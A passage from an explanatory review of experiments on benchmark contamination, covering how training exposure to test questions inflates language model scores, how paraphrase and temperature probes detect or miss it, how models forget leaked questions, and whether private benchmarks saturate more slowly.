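4. Train two adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an existing model. Adapter A learns the registry entries for the first half of the tasks, and adapter B learns those for the second half. The rest of their training material is the same.
5. Test both adapters on all the tasks. For each task, subtract the accuracy of the adapter that didn't see its entry from the accuracy of the one that did.

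Differences in difficulty cancel out because each task appears on both sides of the subtraction. Singh used two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and 2,048 task families, half in Python and half in SQL. Each family contained the original task, a paraphrase, and a version with a changed structure, in which the database tables and columns or the input fields had new names. Singh drew 16 answers to each version from each adapter and each unmodified model, 589,824 in total.

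The table shows how many percentage points exposure added.

| Model and language | Original task | Paraphrase | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All twelve 95 percent intervals exclude zero, which is strong evidence that exposure caused the gains. However, Singh trained each adapter only once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

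The size of the gains is harder to apply to other benchmarks. Without the registry entry, the models could only guess, and they got about 25 percent right. A model that recalls the value in a fraction r of its attempts and guesses in the rest gains 0.75 × r, so a gain of 10.7 points means it recalled the value about 14 percent of the time. If a model could already solve 80 percent of a benchmark, the same rate of recall would add only about 3 points, assuming it recalled the answers to easy and hard questions equally often.

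The gains also depend on the settings. Exposure was heavy, with each registry entry appearing in the training data in two formats, 32 times each. Singh then applied the adapters at only 28 to 44 percent of full strength, with a different strength for each row of the table. Gemma's SQL tasks also used a much higher sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random. Singh attributes the variation between rows to real differences in how models and benchmarks respond to exposure, but these settings could explain some of it.

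### The key that survives rewording

A paraphrase probe can fail badly, as the paraphrase column shows. On Gemma's SQL tasks, exposure raised accuracy by 10.7 points on the original wording and 10.3 on the paraphrase. An auditor comparing the two would have found almost no drop and might have concluded that the score was sound. In two of the four rows, even changing the structure produced no drop.

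But the task's key and its correct value stay the same in all three versions. One of the two training formats was a question about which value belongs to a given key, without any programming task. A model could therefore learn to recall the value from the key alone, and rewording the task would make no difference. The test prompt also encouraged this by stating that the answer could not be worked out and telling the model to guess if it didn't recall the value.

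Most benchmark questions have no such key, and a model can often work out the answer. The wording may then be the main cue for recall, so rewording could remove more of the gain than it did in *LeakScale*. Some questions contain something similar to a key, such as the ID of a SWE-bench task or an unusual set of numbers in a mathematics problem. A paraphrase that keeps these details may leave the score inflated.

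*CleanScore* is better evidence that scores stay inflated when ordinary questions are reworded, because its GSM8K problems have no key. ConStat's estimates and the experiment with rephrased test questions also support this conclusion.

*LeakScale* provides less evidence about perturbation probes because they usually change the answer, but its third version changes the names in the task and keeps the registered value. If Singh had also given each key a new value, a model that recalled the old value would have answered incorrectly and scored lower.

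### Whole test sets in the main training data

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled exposure during the main training stage. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch, adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set to the training data. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies. The models had to write out full solutions, whereas most earlier experiments of this kind used multiple-choice questions.

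With up to 10 copies of the test set in the training data, accuracy stayed close to that of models trained without it. At around 100 copies, accuracy rose steeply. That is a very large amount, because the test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and 100 copies equal about 2 percent of the largest model's training data and a fifth of the smallest model's.

Models began memorizing the test set well before their accuracy rose. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss on the test set and estimated how low it would fall if a model trained on unlimited clean data. With a single copy of the test set in the training data, almost all the models had a loss below that estimate. The estimate is extrapolated from five very small models, but the result fits the general pattern that training can make a text more probable without changing the score.

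The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, and accuracy was at most 0.04 percent regardless of the number of copies. This seems to contradict *CleanScore* and *LeakScale*, but the models Schaeffer and colleagues used were too small to solve competition problems at all. They could probably only reproduce a stored solution, and the new wording no longer matched the stored text. A more capable model can recognize a reworded problem, so larger models shouldn't be expected to lose the entire gain.

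Supervised fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved test-set loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set and worsened it for models that had seen more. The models still learned some mathematics, since their loss on problems with changed numbers usually improved. But they also forgot some of the memorized solutions, and in heavily contaminated models this forgetting had the larger effect on test-set loss. A test score that drops after such training can therefore be a sign that the earlier score was inflated.

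### Temperature and length

Long solutions are harder to recite without error. If a model has a 99 percent chance of reproducing each memorized token, independently of the others, it will recite a 100-token solution in full about 37 percent of the time and a 400-token solution about 2 percent of the time.

In practice, a model usually becomes surer of a memorized text as it goes along. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a formula for the loss at token t:

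loss at token t ≈ E + A × t^(−α).

E is the uncertainty that never goes away, A sets the initial uncertainty above E, and α sets how quickly that excess fades. If E is clearly above zero, the chance of reciting the whole solution falls exponentially with its length. If E is close to zero, the chance falls more slowly, approaching zero when α is at most 1 and leveling off when α is above 1. With E = 0, A = 1 and α = 2, for example, it never drops below about 37 percent.

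A higher temperature makes the model more likely to deviate from the stored text. Accuracy hardly changed up to a temperature of 0.56. At a temperature of 1, it fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models and about 2 for models with 10 copies or fewer. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45 percent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100 percent on solutions of 400 tokens.

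Schaeffer and colleagues call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" for this reason, but it works only if the model has to recite a long text. In *LeakScale*, Gemma gained 10.7 points at a temperature of 1.8 on the SQL tasks, where the answer was a single short value. A model that has memorized only the final answer to a mathematics problem could pass the temperature test in the same way.

### Fewer copies are enough for multiple choice

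A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if it gives the right option a higher probability than the others, so even weak memorization can be enough. Bordt and colleagues trained models on a mixture of questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how accuracy rose with the number of copies of a question in the training data. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by the Chinchilla rule of thumb.

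| Model size (parameters) | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and about 16 for the largest. But most current models train on far more text for their size, which reduces the effect. When the 124-million-parameter model trained on 15 times the recommended amount, 12 copies no longer made a measurable difference. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's later run, at 7 times the recommended amount, four copies added only one point.

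### How much a large model forgets

Dilution is only part of the explanation, because models also forget questions they have already learned. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B and trained it on four copies of every question from four benchmarks. Its accuracy on them rose by an average of 17 points. They then continued normal training for 13 percent of the original run's remaining training time, and 87 percent of the gain disappeared. On WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, the model was no longer significantly better than before the exposure. On HellaSwag and PIQA, about 2 points of the gain remained.

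Forgetting depends on training with new text. When the 124-million-parameter model kept training on the same 100 million tokens after the exposure, the effect settled above zero. Questions repeated evenly throughout training also left a stronger effect than those concentrated near the end, so a question that appears on many web pages may be harder to forget than questions from one large leak.

Experiments like these are too expensive to run on the largest models, so Bordt and colleagues used the training settings to estimate how much of an update's direct contribution remains later in training. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − γλ. When γ is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, only about 5 percent of the direct contribution remains after 100,000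 steps.

By this estimate, OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40 percent of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10 percent. An early update can still affect the final model indirectly by changing the path of later training. But forgetting was faster than estimated in the small model where Bordt and colleagues could check.

This is good evidence that not every leaked question inflates a score. A few copies early in a long training run may not raise it at all. But the estimate for Llama 3 covers only the first tenth of its data, and leaks can also happen late in training. For example, the ZebraLogic questions in Olmo 3's data were in the reinforcement-learning stage, after which there is little or no training to erase their effect.

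### Do private benchmarks last longer?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in how long public and private ones stayed useful. They concluded that keeping test questions private does not by itself prevent saturation. If leaked questions were the main reason benchmarks stop being useful, the private ones should have lasted longer.

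Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. This is different from score inflation. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the uncertainty of that gap. An index near 1 means the scores are almost indistinguishable. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

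A private benchmark can become saturated without any leak if several models have learned to solve it. A leak can also make a benchmark less saturated if one model saw the questions and its competitors didn't. The index therefore can't show how much of any score comes from exposure.

The comparison also had very little power, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If 29 of the 60 are saturated and 4 are picked at random, there is about a 6 percent chance that none of the 4 is saturated. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, that would have been weak evidence that privacy helps.

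The index also depends heavily on how the formula counts a test's questions. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty from the square root of the number of questions, so the 500 questions of MATH-500 count as about 22. The top five scores on MATH-500 ranged from 98.2 to 99.2 percent, which gives an index of 0.92. Using all 500 questions would give about 0.14. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

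The study does support the more limited claim that hiding the questions doesn't guarantee a benchmark will keep distinguishing between the best models. Researchers would need public benchmarks with matched private counterparts to measure how much score inflation privacy prevents.
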